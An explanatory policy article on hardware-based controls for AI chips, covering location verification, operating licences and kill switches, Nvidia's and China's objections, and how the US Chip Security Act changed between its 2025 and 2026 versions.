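Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty are also the least mature. These include secure counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the chip. Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last. CNAS observed in 2024 that a few allied countries contained the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only those countries would need to agree on a common feature. As chipmaking spreads, more governments will have to agree.

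#### Where the timelines come from

In the most widely quoted timeline, from CNAS's January 2024 report, development takes 18 months to four years and the chips take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Ansari uses the same figures to argue that time is short, so the two sources count as one estimate. The people who made it are informed but want the work to happen, and no similar project has been finished to compare it with. The range is wide because the difficulty depends on the attacker.

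In the same month, RAND published its own survey by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues as a working paper, a format it uses to get comments on early research. They looked for features that could justify exempting a chip from US export controls. Besides offline licensing, they described a "fixed set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips. A buyer could use a few chips together but could not combine thousands of them into a supercomputer. Kulp and colleagues assessed what it would take to engineer such features but did not test them.

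According to Ansari, policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written nearly all the work on governing AI through hardware, and they rarely examine the engineering in detail. Engineers who study secure hardware rarely consider governance. So when policy papers agree that a mechanism is feasible, they may only be citing one another.

### Does the control have to be in hardware?

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, cautions that software or firmware may achieve many of the same aims as hardware controls. He thinks hardware is justified only if it resists tampering and binds the buyer from the point of sale.

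The second advantage is that a buyer cannot refuse a feature that is already in the chip when it leaves the factory. A regulator can ask a company to install monitoring software, but a smuggler will not install it. Petrie's firmware design lacks this advantage for chips already in use, because their owners would have to install the update themselves.

PadLock's switch is built into the silicon from the start, but it does badly by Heim's standard because any kernel can change it. It restricts the owner no more than a line in the kernel's start-up code would.

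Advocates of on-chip controls reply that suitable hardware already exists. CNAS (2024) points out that variants are widely used in defence and commercial products. Google, for example, uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The games are the better comparison with export controls, because the player owns the computer and may want to defeat the check. However, players gain too little from cheating to justify hiring a laboratory to attack the chip, so the games don't show whether such hardware would withstand a well-funded attacker.

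Advocates also point to attestation, because without it a regulator reading a company's own logs would have to trust that they were genuine. CNAS argues that operating licences would then deal with owners who had obtained a chip illegally or refused a legally required check.

CNAS accepts much of Heim's point about tampering, though, which is why it wants to introduce the controls gradually. Its January 2024 report sets out three stages:

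1. Chipmakers would add an early operating licence through firmware to chips already bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling.
2. They would then make chips tamper-evident, for places where inspectors can visit occasionally.
3. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections mattered less.

This plan seems sensible as long as nobody treats success at an early stage as proof that the next stage will work. A firmware licence that held up in a cooperative country would have faced few serious attacks.

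CNAS also suggested that the US government promise chipmakers access to export markets if they built specified security features. A company that expected to lose sales to export controls would then have a commercial reason to do the research.

### Locating a chip without being able to stop it

Much of the recent political argument is about a more modest feature, location verification. In a ping-based check, a trusted server times a chip's signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres.

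Reply times could have helped expose the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. A chip that answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds could not be in mainland China, because even the nearest part is too far away for a signal to make the round trip in that time. After the move, replies would take longer than that. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since the network might be busy, but it would give an official a reason to ask where the chip is.

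Location verification doesn't affect the chip's computation, so a chip that responds late, or never responds, keeps working. To turn the check into an off-switch, a designer would have to add a circuit that stops the chip and a rule for when to use it. A geofence does this by letting the chip work only inside an approved area.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

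Fleet Intelligence is a product for companies that want to monitor their own machines, and a smuggler has no reason to use it. It shows that Nvidia can collect this kind of information from a willing customer, but it is much weaker evidence that Nvidia could get accurate information from an unwilling one.

#### What Nvidia has said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement the bill's location measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

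*Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Foster as saying, "They never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. So the evidence is Foster's memory of a conversation, and he supports the bill. The trade association also has an interest, since its members would have to pay for the feature and might lose customers over it.

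The two statements may also be compatible. An engineer could truthfully tell a congressman that a chip can answer a ping, while doubting that the system would work on millions of chips whose owners were trying to fool it. Foster's account is mainly about whether the system can be built, which is a much easier question than whether it would catch smugglers.

### Why Nvidia and China object

Nvidia's strongest public objections are to the power to disable a chip. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had neither and should not have them. He also rejected a comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

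PadLock's switch differs from Petrie's in much the same way. An export regulator wants a switch outside the owner's control, which is what Reber objects to.

CNAS had argued in January 2024 that on-chip controls needed no secret monitoring and no insecure back doors. Part of this disagreement is about words. The operating licence that CNAS describes would be public and documented, so it would not be a back door in the sense of a hidden way in. But a manufacturer or regulator could stop a customer's chips by declining to renew the licence, and most people would call that a kill switch. Whichever name is used, the security risk depends on how easily a thief could steal the signing key and how much damage they could do with it.

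China's government objects to tracking as well. At the end of July 2025, a few days before Reber's post, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a back door.

A feature that is easy to build may still lose a chipmaker sales. A customer in China, or in any other country that distrusts the United States, may not care whether a chip only reports its location or can also be switched off. The customer would have to trust Nvidia's description of the feature, and may prefer a slower chip from a local company. Even if a control is technically feasible, it will end up on fewer of the world's chips if it drives buyers away.

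### The Chip Security Act

The US bill that would require location checks has become less strict since its introduction. PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act* summarises the House version of 15 May 2025, under which AI chips would have needed location verification before export. Export licence holders would have had to report credible signs that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The House Rules Committee (2025) text from that August still required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

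Later versions of the bill made location verification one option among several. The table compares the bill as introduced, the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (which Rehman quotes), and a version dated 28 June. Representative Huizenga proposed adding the June text to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Version | Location check | Report of suspected tampering | Deadline for the first requirements |
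|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Required | Required | 180 days |
| March 2026, committee | One option among several | Required | One year |
| June 2026, amendment | One option among several | Left to the Commerce Department | One year |

The March text called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement on tampering, but the June text makes that requirement optional by saying the rule "may include" it.

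#### What would count as a security mechanism

The Senate bill as introduced, which the U.S. Congress publishes online, defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. On that wording alone, a locked door might have qualified. Huizenga's version has the same opening but adds examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
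- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- pings from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Audits and statements don't require a special feature in the chip. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad could perhaps comply by keeping good records and tight control of the building. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, giving a dishonest owner time to hide the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at short notice for this reason.

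The definition fits Heim's caution fairly well. Congress would require reliable evidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, but would let the Commerce Department decide where software or an inspector would be enough. Requirements could also differ by region and company.

#### What the June text leaves out

Huizenga's version states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the department to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

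This wording is weaker than a ban. It means that Congress has not ordered the department to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other powers unchanged. Still, a chipmaker could cite the clause if an official tried to use the Act to demand a kill switch.

The text also excludes ordinary central processors and chips that are not for data centres. The Act would therefore not cover a processor with PadLock or most other chips with a comparable switch.

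#### Why the deadlines are short

The one-year deadline is shorter than CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years, but Huizenga's version does not yet require the hard engineering, only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law.

If the president signed the text on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The final rule, and the requirement itself, would be due by the end of December 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to finish assessing stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require any it considered appropriate, so they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow, given how fast AI is improving.

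The later assessment could give security researchers an estimate they lack, because the department would have to work out what it would cost to tamper with or disable the mechanisms "at-scale". A single laboratory attack cannot provide that figure. The department would also have to consider whether each mechanism might introduce new weaknesses, which is Reber's concern. The quality of the findings would depend on whether anyone attacked real chips to get them, which the text doesn't specifically require.

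The department could waive the requirements if it found that they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures. The department could also recommend looser export controls for chips that have the mechanisms, an inducement like the one CNAS proposed.

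#### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law. Huizenga had proposed the amendment, but that doesn't mean the House added it to its defence bill. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and negotiations with the Senate over the final package continued into December.

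On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, because Newsroom America had listed it in November among three chip-security bills under consideration. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text has a good chance of becoming law. The Act's wording could still differ from both the March and June versions.

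The AI Overwatch Act, the most prominent of the three, would instead bar Nvidia and other firms from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. A sales ban requires no new feature on the chip, but it gives smugglers more reason to evade it, and officials would still need to know where the chips had gone.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. The bill would therefore require a power to disable chips, which Huizenga's version carefully avoids ordering. A firmware version might be possible fairly soon, but one that could withstand a determined owner would still need the security work that CNAS expected to take at least 18 months.
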